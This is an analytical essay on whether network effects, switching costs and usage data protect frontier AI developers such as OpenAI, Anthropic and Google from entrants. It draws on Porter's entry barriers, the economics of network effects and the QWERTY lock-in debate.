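# Network effects and switching costs as entry barriers among frontier AI developers

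## Porter's account of entry barriers and the market it is applied to here

Network effects and switching costs are two reasons a new company may fail to win customers from an established one. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user because other people use it; the telephone is the usual example. A switching cost is an expense that a buyer bears only because it changes supplier, such as retraining staff on new software. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, counts both among the barriers to entering an industry.

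Both ideas are relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability available. If customers value a product more when others use it, or find it difficult or expensive to switch, a developer that is ahead today could keep its customers even after rivals match its models. Otherwise, unless something else protects it, its lead lasts only as long as its models are better or cheaper. The difference may matter for safety as well as profit, because a developer with little fear of losing customers works under different pressures from one that could lose them quickly.

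### The five forces and the threat of entry

A company competes for profit with more than its direct rivals. Porter (2008), in *The Five Competitive Forces That Shape Strategy*, lists five forces: rivalry among existing competitors, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, the bargaining power of suppliers and the bargaining power of buyers. A substitute does the same job by other means, as a video call replaces a business trip. Powerful suppliers take profit out of an industry by charging more, and powerful buyers do so by holding out for lower prices. Together the forces determine how much of the value an industry creates stays with its companies. Profitability therefore varies widely between industries; from 1992 to 2006, American makers of soft drinks and packaged software earned almost six times the return on invested capital that airlines earned.

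The threat of entry limits profit because newcomers add capacity and want market share. Established firms that expect newcomers must hold down prices or spend more to keep their customers, even if nobody ever enters. Porter's *Competitive Strategy* (1980) expresses this idea as an "entry deterring price", at which the rewards a newcomer expects just balance the expected costs of overcoming the barriers and risking retaliation. If the going price is higher, newcomers enter.

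Two things therefore keep newcomers away, the barriers and the reaction they expect from incumbents. Porter expects a strong reaction where incumbents have spare cash, where high fixed costs tempt them to cut prices, and where the industry grows so slowly that a newcomer can gain sales only by taking them from existing firms. Frontier AI partly fits this description. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before offering shares to the public. But demand has been growing fast, so a newcomer can find customers who do not yet have a supplier.

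### The seven barriers

Porter defines entry barriers as "advantages that incumbents have relative to new entrants" and gives seven sources of them:

1. Supply-side economies of scale. A firm that produces more can spread its fixed costs over more units, so an entrant must start large or accept higher costs.
2. Demand-side benefits of scale, which Porter also calls network effects.
3. Customer switching costs.
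4. Capital requirements, meaning the large sums that a firm must invest in order to compete at all, including the losses of its first years.
5. Incumbency advantages independent of size, such as proprietary technology, an established brand or accumulated experience.
6. Unequal access to distribution channels. A new food product, for instance, has to push another off the supermarket shelf.
7. Restrictive government policy, which covers licences and patents and also safety rules that weigh more heavily on small newcomers than on large incumbents.

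Demand-side benefits of scale arise when a buyer's willingness to pay for a company's product rises "with the number of other buyers who also patronize the company". They hurt an entrant because fewer customers are willing to buy from it, and those who are will pay less until it has a large customer base.

Porter puts two different things under this heading. The first is trust, which may lead buyers to prefer a large supplier for a crucial product, as in the old saying that "no one ever got fired for buying from IBM". The second is the value of the other customers themselves, as when people auction goods on eBay because the bidders are there. Only the second is a network effect in the strict sense. A manager who buys from IBM because everyone else does is using other people's choices as evidence about quality, and a good independent test of a rival's machines could replace that evidence,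 but it could not replace the bidders an eBay seller needs. Businesses can try out a rival AI model on their own work before they commit to it, so a reputation that rests on size alone may be easier to overcome than a true network effect.

*Understanding Industry Structure*, an earlier teaching note (Porter, 2006), adds that a large user base can also make a product more attractive through complementary products. Computer users chose Microsoft's Windows partly to be compatible with other users, and partly because its many users had attracted independent programmers, who wrote more software for it. Economists call the benefit of compatibility a direct network effect and the benefit of more software an indirect one.

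Porter's 2008 definition of switching costs is "fixed costs that buyers face when they change suppliers". "Fixed" means that the cost does not grow with the amount the buyer later purchases. *Competitive Strategy* (1980) has "one-time costs facing the buyer", which excludes a new supplier's higher price, since the buyer pays that with every purchase. Porter's main example is SAP's software, which large firms use to run their accounts, stock and orders. A firm that wants to leave SAP has to move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild internal processes that it had adapted to the program, all while depending on the program every day. *Competitive Strategy* gives an example from hospitals, where competing brands of intravenous drip needed different procedures and different hardware for hanging the bottles, and nurses resisted the change. The same passage includes the "psychic" cost of ending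 a relationship.

Porter regards the switching cost as something an analyst can estimate, because it determines how much a rival must offer to win a customer. If changing supplier costs a firm $60,000 and the firm expects to stay with the new one for three years, the rival must be better or cheaper by more than $20,000 a year, leaving interest aside. If the firm expects to move again after one year, the rival must offer more than $60,000 in that year.

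### How the two barriers came onto the list

Neither barrier was on the original list. Porter (1979), in *How Competitive Forces Shape Strategy*, named six: economies of scale, product differentiation, capital requirements, cost disadvantages independent of size, access to distribution channels and government policy. Switching costs did appear in that article, with nearly the definition they have now, but under the power of suppliers. The worry there was that a company tied to its supplier would have to pay whatever the supplier asked. A year later *Competitive Strategy* made them an entry barrier in their own right. (The book still announces "six major sources" and then goes through seven.)

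Network effects entered Porter's account later, and he was at first wary of them. In *Strategy and the Internet*, Porter (2001) disputed the belief, common during the dot-com boom, that the internet would raise switching costs and create strong network effects, so that whoever came first would win. He replied that online buyers could change supplier with a few clicks, and that common data standards were making switching even easier. He granted that e-mail, instant messaging and auctions had network effects and that these could raise barriers to entry, but only where they were proprietary to one company. For example, each new e-mail user makes e-mail more useful to all the others, but no provider gains an advantage from this, because messages can travel between any two providers.

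The same article gives reasons why even a proprietary network effect may be limited. The benefit of extra users often tails off once a product has enough of them. A product also tends to attract the customers it suits best first, so as it spreads it serves the remaining ones less well, which leaves room for a competitor with a different offering. Building the network may also cost as much as it later brings in.

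Demand-side benefits of scale became a separate item only in the teaching note, which Porter revised in 2007, and then in the 2008 article. Product differentiation was no longer a separate heading, and by 2008 brand had become one of the incumbency advantages. The 2008 entry on network effects omits the condition that they be proprietary. This omission makes the list less useful for AI, where it is easy to find some way that users benefit from each other but much harder to show that the benefit is limited to one developer's products.

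### Two cautions about barriers

Porter warns against overstating how much capital requirements deter entry. If an industry's returns are attractive and likely to remain so, and capital markets work well, investors will fund entrants. New airlines keep appearing because lenders will finance aircraft, which hold their resale value.

The airline example does not fully apply to AI, because nobody can resell the computing time used in a failed training run. Porter says the barrier is greatest where the spending is unrecoverable, as in research and development. *Competitive Strategy* adds that investors who back an entrant will charge it a premium for the risk, which gives established firms an advantage. Even so, investors have put very large sums into frontier developers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's account. This is good evidence that investors will finance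 a recent entrant once it has customers and a competitive model, but weaker evidence that they would finance a company starting today with neither.

The height of a barrier also depends on the entrant, which may be a start-up, a foreign firm or a company in a related industry. Gillette could move into disposable lighters more cheaply than most firms because it already distributed razors to shops. Among AI developers, Google entered the market with its own data centres and chips, and with a search engine and phone software that already reached a large part of the world's population. An argument that nobody can enter has to hold for companies like Google as well as for start-ups.

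### What frontier developers sell

The products come in four main forms. An assistant is an application, such as ChatGPT, in which a person types or speaks to a model; developers offer it free with limits or by subscription. An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, and the developer charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. An agent uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by reading a company's code, changing it and running the tests. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A customer of such an open-weight model can switch hosting companies and keep using the same model.

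In late 2026 the main sellers of closed-weight models are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Moonshot in China and Mistral in France offer models with downloadable weights. Alibaba has released the weights of some Qwen models and kept others closed. Amazon's earlier Nova models are closed, but it released the weights of a newer model, Ergo, in December 2026.

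Porter puts two products in the same industry if they face much the same buyers, suppliers and barriers to entry. Large differences in more than one of the five forces suggest separate industries. Motor oil for cars and motor oil for trucks may be nearly the same liquid, but Porter treats them as two industries because the companies that sell them face different customers and use different channels. The four AI products draw on the same suppliers of chips and often on the same model. But their buyers range from a student with a free account to a bank whose software sends millions of requests a day, and there is no reason to expect both to face the same switching costs. Training frontier models is probably best seen as one industry whose output goes into several markets. A start-up can enter some of those markets without training a model, by building an assistant or an agent on one it rents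 through an API.

### Entry, concentration and durability

Discussions of AI competition often conflate three claims: that entry is hard, that the market has few sellers, and that the same firm will stay ahead. Each can be true without the others. For example, mergers among New York's banks in the 1980s and 1990s left few sellers for a time, but entry was still possible, and Wachovia, Bank of America and Washington Mutual then moved in. Similarly, three AI developers that no newcomer can challenge might still overtake one another every few months.

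Porter also distinguishes, in the 2001 article, between industry structure, which sets the profit of the average competitor, and sustainable competitive advantage, which lets one company do better than the average. Barriers differ in which of the two they support. The cost of training a frontier model keeps outsiders out, but it gives no developer an edge over another that has paid it. Switching costs make it harder for both newcomers and established rivals to win a developer's existing customers. A proprietary network effect favours whichever firm has the most users, and can push a market towards a single supplier. The expense of training is therefore not enough to show that one particular company will remain dominant. That conclusion also requires a lasting advantage over established rivals, and network effects and switching costs are among the few things that could provide one.

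Naming the wrong barrier also leads to wrong forecasts. When music went online, some analysts predicted thousands of new record labels because they thought physical distribution had kept newcomers out. Distribution became cheap, but new labels remained rare. Porter points out that the large labels' real advantages were that they could spread their risk across many new artists and had the power to get those artists heard.

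The usual measure of concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a market with a single seller has an HHI of 10,000. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American authorities use to review mergers, counts any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Six equal firms give an HHI of 1,667 and five give 2,000, so a market of five equal firms counts as highly concentrated however hard they compete. The threshold is partly a matter of convention, since the agencies raised it in 2010 and returned to the older figure in 2023. The 2023 guidelines outlasted the change of administration, according to *MA Review in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of merger policy by the trade association ACT.

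The HHI does not measure how long firms keep their market shares. If three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. If the largest and smallest swap shares within a year, the HHI is still 3,800, even though the leader has lost more than half its share.

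## Network effects and whether AI products have them

Network effects can be direct, as with the telephone, or indirect, as when Windows's many users attracted programmers. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, included both effects in one model of competition between firms. They also found an indirect effect in car repairs. Foreign manufacturers at first sold fewer cars in America because buyers knew that their service networks were sparse.

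Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner published a related model in the same year, in which a firm's benefit from a technology depends on the technology itself and on how many other firms choose it. The economist Stephen Margolis quotes their term for the indirect effect, "market-mediated". This effect reaches the user through the price and supply of other goods, such as software or spare parts.

### A simple formula

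Katz and Shapiro write the most a customer will pay as r + v(y). Here r is what the product is worth to that customer on its own, and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the customer expects to have y members. A simpler version makes the arithmetic easier:

value to a user = a + b·n

The stand-alone value, a, is what the product would be worth if nobody else had it, which for a telephone is nothing. The customer expects n other users, and each adds b to the product's value.

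Suppose b is $0.20 a month for every million users. An incumbent with 100 million users then gives each of them $20 a month of value that an entrant with no users cannot offer. If the products are otherwise identical and the incumbent charges $20 a month, the entrant has to give its product away to match the incumbent's offer. To win a customer at the same price, the entrant needs a product whose stand-alone value is more than $20 a month higher than the incumbent's.

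Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional user adds less value than the one before, until further users add almost nothing. A constant b therefore overstates the advantage of very large incumbents. If the benefit in the example stopped growing at 10 million users, it would be worth only $2 a month, and an entrant that reached 10 million users would have no disadvantage.

### Why expectations can tip a market

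Now suppose the entrant's product is worth $15 a month more to each user. Someone who moves alone gains $15 and loses $20, so nobody moves alone. Yet if all 100 million moved, each would be $15 a month better off.

What each person does therefore depends on what that person expects the others to do. If a user expects x million people to move, the entrant's network will be worth 0.2x dollars a month and the incumbent's 0.2(100 − x). Moving pays when

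15 + 0.2x > 0.2(100 − x)

which is true when x is greater than 12.5. If users expect fewer than 12.5 million to move, they all stay. If they expect more, they all go. Both expectations come true, and nothing about the two products determines which one people will hold. A market like this tends to tip, meaning that it moves towards a single supplier once that supplier is ahead or people expect it to be.

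Katz and Shapiro get the same result in a model where firms choose how much to sell. Customers form expectations about the size of each firm's network, the firms then set their output, and customers buy at the resulting prices. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the expectations are correct. When the products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can support several equilibria, some with one seller and some with more.

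Their equations also imply that one firm can hold the whole market against an equally good rival only if the network benefit at that firm's size is at least as large as the most any customer would pay, above the cost of production, for the product with no network. A telephone company meets this condition easily, but a product that is very useful on its own may never meet it, which matters a good deal for AI.

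### How an entrant can get round the barrier

A network effect protects an incumbent only because its users decide separately. If they can move together, the entrant in the example wins with an advantage of $15, or even $1. Moving 100 million strangers together is nearly impossible, but often only a small group of fellow users matters to each user. For instance, when the benefit comes from sharing documents with colleagues, an employer can move the whole staff at once.

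When people move gradually, those who go first lose the most. In the example, the earliest movers lose $5 a month, and the loss shrinks to nothing as the entrant approaches 12.5 million users. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call the resulting reluctance to move "excess inertia". (They also describe the opposite, "excess momentum", in which users rush to a new standard and strand those who stay with the old one.) An entrant can pay people to go first by offering the first 12.5 million users a discount of slightly over $5 a month. This would cost about $63 million a month, which is not much for a company with a frontier developer's funds. But the incumbent can respond with a temporary price cut, which Farrell and Saloner show can keep an entrant out permanently.

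Users may also keep both products, which economists call multi-homing. Suppose the entrant's product does a few jobs better, and adding it to the incumbent's is worth $8 a month to a user. The user will add it at any price below $8 and keep the $20 benefit of the incumbent's network, so the entrant no longer has to offer more than $20 in value. Everyone who uses both products also enlarges both networks. Multi-homing is cheap if at least one product is free, and less attractive when each requires a subscription.

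In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) treat multi-homing and converters as ways of making products compatible. Full compatibility removes the incumbent's advantage because both firms' customers then belong to the same network. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the only equilibrium under full compatibility is one in which the firms have equal shares. Katz and Shapiro also find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while small firms tend to favour it. In a survey of work on network effects and switching costs, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

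If b is zero, none of these manoeuvres is necessary. Each of the incumbent's 100 million users then gains nothing from the others using the product, so everybody should prefer an entrant whose product is better by $1 a month, whatever the others do. The incumbent may still keep customers who find it troublesome to leave, but this is because of a switching cost rather than a network effect.

### Do markets really get stuck with worse products?

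The theory shows that a market can stay with an inferior product. Economists have argued for forty years about how often this happens, and much of the debate has been about typewriter keyboard layouts.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the QWERTY keyboard became standard. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing. One rival, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. The pioneers of touch typing then developed it on Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists already knew how to use. Typewriter makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn a layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main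 producers of rival designs began offering QWERTY.

David thought the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak patented a different layout in the 1930s. David cites wartime experiments by the US Navy in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, discusses a Navy study that retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and reported that their speed rose by 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. A comparison group of 18 typists, retrained on QWERTY, improved by 28 per cent. But the Navy compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging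 the early tests alone had cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also cite a later researcher's report that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, conducted the experiment himself.

In a later test, reported in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and measured a 4.0 per cent advantage for Dvorak. Eight people typing letter pairs is limited evidence, but if the true advantage is close to that, most typists were probably right not to switch to Dvorak.

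The weakness of this famous example does not show that lock-in is rare. David cautioned that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way. Liebowitz and Margolis give examples against lock-in, such as the move from DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, to Windows. They also note that people who moved to Windows could keep their DOS hardware, while those who moved to an Apple Macintosh could not. That example therefore fits the theory quite well, since compatibility makes moving easy.

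Laboratory experiments avoid disputes over which product is better because the experimenter decides. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of them inferior. In sixty repetitions, "our subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, 2009).

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students. The students played in groups of four, two of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. They earned more when players of the opposite type chose the same platform. For the first five periods only one platform was open, and for the next ten they could choose. With the original payoffs, most groups that began on the inferior platform soon moved to the better one, whose share stayed above 80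 per cent after the eighth period. Heggedal and Helland then increased one payoff on the inferior platform, which a player could receive only when the group had not settled on a single platform. Under standard theory this change should make no difference, but the better platform's share stayed below 30 per cent.

They attribute the failure to simple learning, in which players repeated whatever had recently brought high rewards. They also found that a period in which only the inferior platform was open made players less likely to coordinate on the better one later. So people can escape from an inferior platform, but not reliably, and small details of the rewards can decide the outcome. All of these experiments build a network effect into the rules, so their results apply to AI products only if those products have network effects too.

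### Size can help without a network effect

Many advantages of being large look like network effects. In a footnote, Katz and Shapiro list three "more subtle" sources of the same pattern: information about popular brands is easier to find, buyers take market share as a sign of quality, and people like to have what others have. These can all help a leading AI developer. An office manager may choose ChatGPT because every colleague has heard of it, and will easily find advice on how to use it. But, as with IBM's reputation, a rival can overcome much of this advantage by letting people try its product.

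One way to tell whether a product has network effects is to imagine that all its users but one left overnight, while its price and quality stayed the same, and consider whether the remaining user would notice without being told. An eBay seller would notice by the end of the auction because nobody would bid, but someone who uses an assistant to draft letters would not notice at all. An indirect network effect would take longer to show, as outside developers stopped updating their apps.

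Lower unit costs are also distinct from network effects. A developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more of them and may charge less as a result, so in a loose sense each customer benefits from the rest. Liebowitz and Margolis object in an essay that, by this reasoning, almost any industry whose costs fall as it grows would count as a network. If more computer sales make chips cheaper, the cause is how chips are made, and calling the saving a benefit that computer users confer on each other directs attention to the wrong market. Learning from usage is a separate case because it depends on what the developer does with the data.

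### Chat assistants

An AI assistant has high stand-alone value because it can answer a question, correct an essay or write a program for someone who knows no other user. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) describes most generative AI tools as "single-sided", meaning that they serve individuals and do not connect groups of users with each other. The paper says this is why the cycle in which more users make a product more valuable, and so attract still more users, had not taken hold by mid-2025.

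Three of them had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases about AI, and Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after they had gathered the data. But writers who worry much more about concentration agree with them on this point. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which reviews the market as of October 2024, calls network effects "less pronounced" for AI models than for social media. It warns that the market could tip to a monopoly or a small group of firms, but bases that warning on training costs, data, user inertia and the use of AI to build better AI.

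Developers have since added features that connect users. ChatGPT has had group chats since late 2025, which let several people share one conversation with the model. OpenAI announced shared spaces in September 2026, according to Alta Densidad's *OpenAI convierte a ChatGPT en una plataforma de agentes* (2026), a report in Spanish. These features can produce a direct network effect. If my colleagues keep a project in a shared ChatGPT space, I have a reason to use ChatGPT apart from the quality of its answers.

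The network effect in a shared space, however, depends on the number of people who work on the project. Suppose each colleague in the space adds $2 a month to its value for each of the others. In a team of ten, every member gets $18 a month of value from the other nine and nothing from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of other users. To win over the team, an entrant has to persuade ten people who talk to each other every day, or the manager who pays for their accounts. This is more like an office choosing a word processor than people choosing a social network. Switching could become harder if teams overlapped, so that most people shared spaces with clients, suppliers and friends who also shared spaces with others, because no single manager could then move everyone.

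Merely sharing an assistant's output creates a much weaker network effect, because a letter or spreadsheet made with one assistant is just as useful to someone who uses another.

OpenAI built one product that relied on network effects from the start. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a video-generation model and a new Sora app, which The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes as "TikTok-like". Such an app becomes more interesting as more people post to it. It reached the top of Apple's App Store, but its downloads then kept falling, according to *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, about seven months after launch.

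Sora's closure is only partly a test of network effects. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI shut the app down because it used too much computing power, and The Information describes the decision as part of wider cuts to projects that needed many servers. A social app can normally wait for its network to grow because each extra user costs very little. Sora's users cost a great deal, so OpenAI had to spend heavily on the growth that might have made the app hard to leave. The Information also reports a plan to revive Sora, so OpenAI may try again. Even if Sora had succeeded, its network would have protected the video app much more than ChatGPT, unless people needed one to use the other.

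### Apps inside assistants

An indirect network effect would work as it did for Windows, where more users attracted more developers, who wrote more apps, which attracted more users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the first half of this argument in October 2025 when he told developers that apps built for ChatGPT could "reach hundreds of millions of chat users", as VentureBeat's *OpenAI Dev Day 2025* (2025) reports.

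OpenAI has tried several times to get others to build on ChatGPT. In 2023 it introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, but it withdrew them in 2024. In January 2024 it opened the GPT Store, where people could publish customised versions of ChatGPT. In October 2025 it launched apps that run within a conversation. *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Booking.com, Canva, Spotify and Zillow among the first partners.

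In September 2026 OpenAI expanded the scheme again. According to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026), it wanted to reposition ChatGPT as an app store for AI, where companies such as Adobe could offer their software. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes the main parts as full apps inside ChatGPT, a directory of them, and automatic recommendations during conversations. Large companies also have a separate catalogue of approved software.

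These efforts had not yet produced anything comparable to the software that once tied people to Windows. According to *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcements, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by then, by OpenAI's count, but had not fully used its potential as a place to find and run apps. Less than two weeks later, *There's an AI app store waiting to happen* (Miller, 2026) said that the AI companies "haven't quite figured it out". It compared them to Apple, which launched the iPhone without an app store because it expected to write all the useful software itself. The comparison can be read as encouraging for OpenAI, since Apple's store succeeded despite the late start. Four attempts in four years suggest that the earlier ones did not hold users by themselves, although companies also improve platforms that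 are doing well.

Even a popular app store would be a barrier to entry only if rivals could not offer the same apps. Windows had this advantage because programs written for it did not run on Apple computers and were expensive to rewrite. Booking.com and Spotify already reach their customers through websites and phone apps, and they have good reason to appear in Gemini and Claude as well. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard, makes this cheaper by letting one connector serve several assistants. When developers offer their apps on several assistants, the apps make assistants in general more useful but give any one of them little advantage over the others.

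Connectors to a person's own e-mail, calendar and files make an assistant more useful, but their value does not depend on how many other people have connected theirs. According to the Tencent article, changing assistants quickly becomes harder once someone has linked these accounts. The connectors therefore create a switching cost rather than a network effect.

Another of the September announcements has more potential to create a true network effect. Shipper reports that people can use their ChatGPT subscription to pay for AI features in other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners. A subscription becomes more valuable as more apps accept it, and apps have more reason to accept it as more people subscribe. Payment cards grew in the same way. But the effect is limited, since most shops accept more than one card, and an app could similarly accept subscriptions from several developers.

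Better models may reduce the need for outside developers. In *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, Pathak (2026) tried a feature that lets ChatGPT produce small interactive apps on request, and judged it "not ready for prime time". Pathak had also asked Claude to build a budgeting tool and a dashboard for a share portfolio. If assistants become good at this, a newcomer with a strong model could offer many useful apps at launch without first attracting outside developers. Services such as Spotify would still matter because they have music licences, which a model cannot supply.

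### APIs

A bank that sends requests to a model through an API gains almost nothing directly from other companies using the same API. OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers had built with its products, but its model would answer the bank's request in the same way if there were far fewer.

Users of a popular API benefit indirectly because it has more code libraries, more published examples and more programmers who already know it. These benefits matter most when an interface is unusual or difficult to learn, but model providers use broadly similar interfaces. Some have copied OpenAI's format, and an AI coding agent can make most of the remaining code changes. A rival that accepts the same requests joins the incumbent's network in Katz and Shapiro's sense, because the same software works with both.

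In the short run, other customers may even make the service worse for each user. An API's customers share the same chips, and when the chips are busy, answers come more slowly or the provider limits how much each customer can send. The b in the formula is then negative. If every million additional users caused delays that reduced the service's value to each user by $0.02 a month, 100 million users would reduce it by $2 a month, and an entrant with spare machines would have that much of an advantage. OpenAI's decision to close Sora to save computing power shows that even a very large developer can run short.

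Congestion is probably temporary in most cases, because new customers bring in money to pay for more chips. A provider can also charge extra for priority. But additional users can still make an API service worse for others, which makes it quite unlike a telephone network, where people join to reach the other subscribers.

### Open-weight models

When a model has open weights, its developer may not receive the benefit of any network effects, because another company often runs the model for customers.

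Some network effects favour a particular family of models. Many people publish fine-tunes, which are models they have trained further for a special purpose, such as reading German contracts. A law firm may choose Alibaba's Qwen family because a suitable fine-tune already exists, and its choice makes further work on Qwen more worthwhile. This indirect network effect is partly specific to the family, because many fine-tuners publish small add-on files that fit only the model they were made for.

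Even if a model family has network effects, its developer may earn little from them. Katz and Shapiro observe that the number of phonographs sold under any one brand did not affect the supply of records, because every record played on every brand. Hosting companies are in the same position as the phonograph makers. If a hundred published fine-tunes make Qwen more attractive, they make it more attractive on every host, and Alibaba gains revenue only when a customer chooses Alibaba's cloud service or moves to one of its closed models.

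Other network effects benefit all open models at once. Programs that run models efficiently, such as vLLM, support many model families, as do common tools for fine-tuning and testing. A new developer that releases weights in a familiar form can use this software from the beginning, so the work people did for earlier models also helps entrants.

### Facebook, eBay and Windows

AI assistants depend much less on network effects than the large internet companies that people often have in mind when they expect AI to become a monopoly. Facebook is valuable mainly because one's friends are there, and a person cannot take them along to a better site, whereas an assistant can do nearly everything without the user's friends on it. For network effects alone to leave room for just one of several equally good assistants, Katz and Shapiro's condition requires the network benefit, b·n, to be at least as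 large as the highest value any customer places on the assistant by itself, minus the cost of running it. For most present uses, b·n is far smaller than that.

Unlike eBay, an AI assistant does not usually bring two groups together. That could change if people let agents do their shopping. Shops would want to be easy for those agents to deal with, and might put most effort into the agent with the most customers. An entrant's agent would then find worse offers or fewer shops, as a small auction site attracts fewer bidders. Asoni and colleagues similarly allow that developers could build their models into platforms that connect groups of users and collect data from them, which might bring back the mechanisms that made earlier internet markets tip. For the largest agent's advantage to last, shops would also have to give one developer's agents access or prices that they refuse to others. If any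 agent can use the same website or public interface, an entrant's agent can reach the shops just as easily.

Windows is the closest comparison for OpenAI's present plans, and whether ChatGPT gains a similar network effect depends mostly on whether it has important apps that work nowhere else. It might get them because OpenAI pays for exclusivity, or because developers rely on features that only ChatGPT has, such as its subscriptions and user accounts. Successful new companies whose products exist only inside one assistant would be better evidence of this effect than the number of apps in the directory, as would users who stay with a weaker model because an app they need is missing elsewhere.

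A developer that already owns a consumer network can offer its assistant there, as Meta can with WhatsApp. The network effect belongs to the messaging service. It gives the assistant a large audience, but the assistant's answers do not become more useful as that audience grows. People can also use a rival assistant such as Claude while still using WhatsApp to message their friends.

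## Users' data as an advantage over entrants

A larger audience can help a developer improve its assistant's answers if the developer studies how those people use the product and trains a better model. This is called data feedback. In an article summarised in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, the economist Andrei Hagiu calls it "usually wrong" to assume, as many executives do, that data feedback gives the leading firm an unbeatable advantage.

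The supposed loop begins when people use the product and their behaviour shows where it works and where it fails. A programmer, for instance, accepts a suggestion, rewrites it or gives up. The developer turns records of this behaviour into training examples and uses them to train a better model, which attracts more users, who produce more records.

The strength of this feedback loop depends on how many more users each gain in users attracts. Suppose a developer wins 10 per cent more users, and their data improves the model just enough to attract another 2 per cent. Those users bring in a further 0.4 per cent, and so on, until total growth levels off at 12.5 per cent. The loop could drive out rivals on its own only if each round brought in at least as many users as the one before. A weaker loop still benefits the leader, but a rival could easily outweigh that benefit by cutting its price or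 releasing a good new model.

### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users from learning about a single user. Google Maps learns across users when it uses data from all drivers to predict traffic for each one. A Nest thermostat learns what temperatures one household likes. Learning across users improves the product even for people who have never tried it, so it can act like a network effect. Learning about one user improves the product only for that user, who has more to lose by switching the longer they stay. An AI assistant's memory of its user therefore creates a switching cost.

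Even learning across users differs from a telephone network's effects, because the model would keep what it had learned from other users if they all left. A customer can therefore usually judge the product as it is now, without guessing what other customers will do. The working version of the article (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) identifies two exceptions. Customers have to consider each other's choices if the product improves while they are still using it, or if the firm learns in both ways at once. In the second case, a customer who expects to become attached to a product wants it to be the one that will improve most. AI assistants may fit both exceptions. Still, *Data-enabled learning* concludes that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to cause lock-in.

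In their model, the product's value to a customer is

s + f(N)

where s is its value before any learning, N is the amount of past usage and f(N) is the value added by learning from it. The function f rises to a ceiling, after which more data adds nothing.

Suppose the ceiling is $6 a month, a firm serving the market gains $0.50 each month until it reaches the ceiling after a year, and the incumbent has already reached it. An entrant whose product is otherwise identical must offer a discount of $6 in its first month, $5.50 in its second and so on, or $39 per customer over the year. After that its product only matches the incumbent's, so if the incumbent sells at cost, the entrant never recovers the money.

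Now suppose the entrant's product is worth $2 a month more before any learning. Its discounts total only $18, and after nine months it can charge more than the incumbent. Ignoring interest, it recovers the $18 by the twentieth month. The incumbent's data keeps out an equally good rival but not a moderately better one with patient investors, which frontier developers have had.

Usage data protects an AI developer from entrants only if they cannot get equivalent data elsewhere and more of it still improves the model. The developer must also use the data before it goes out of date and prevent rivals from copying the resulting improvements.

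### Evidence from shops and search engines

The best measurements of returns to usage data come from older products. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied sales forecasts at Amazon. Forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew longer, but data on more products made essentially no difference. In theory, the error due to a short history is inversely proportional to the square root of the history's length, so it takes four years of data to halve the error left after one year, and sixteen years to halve it again.

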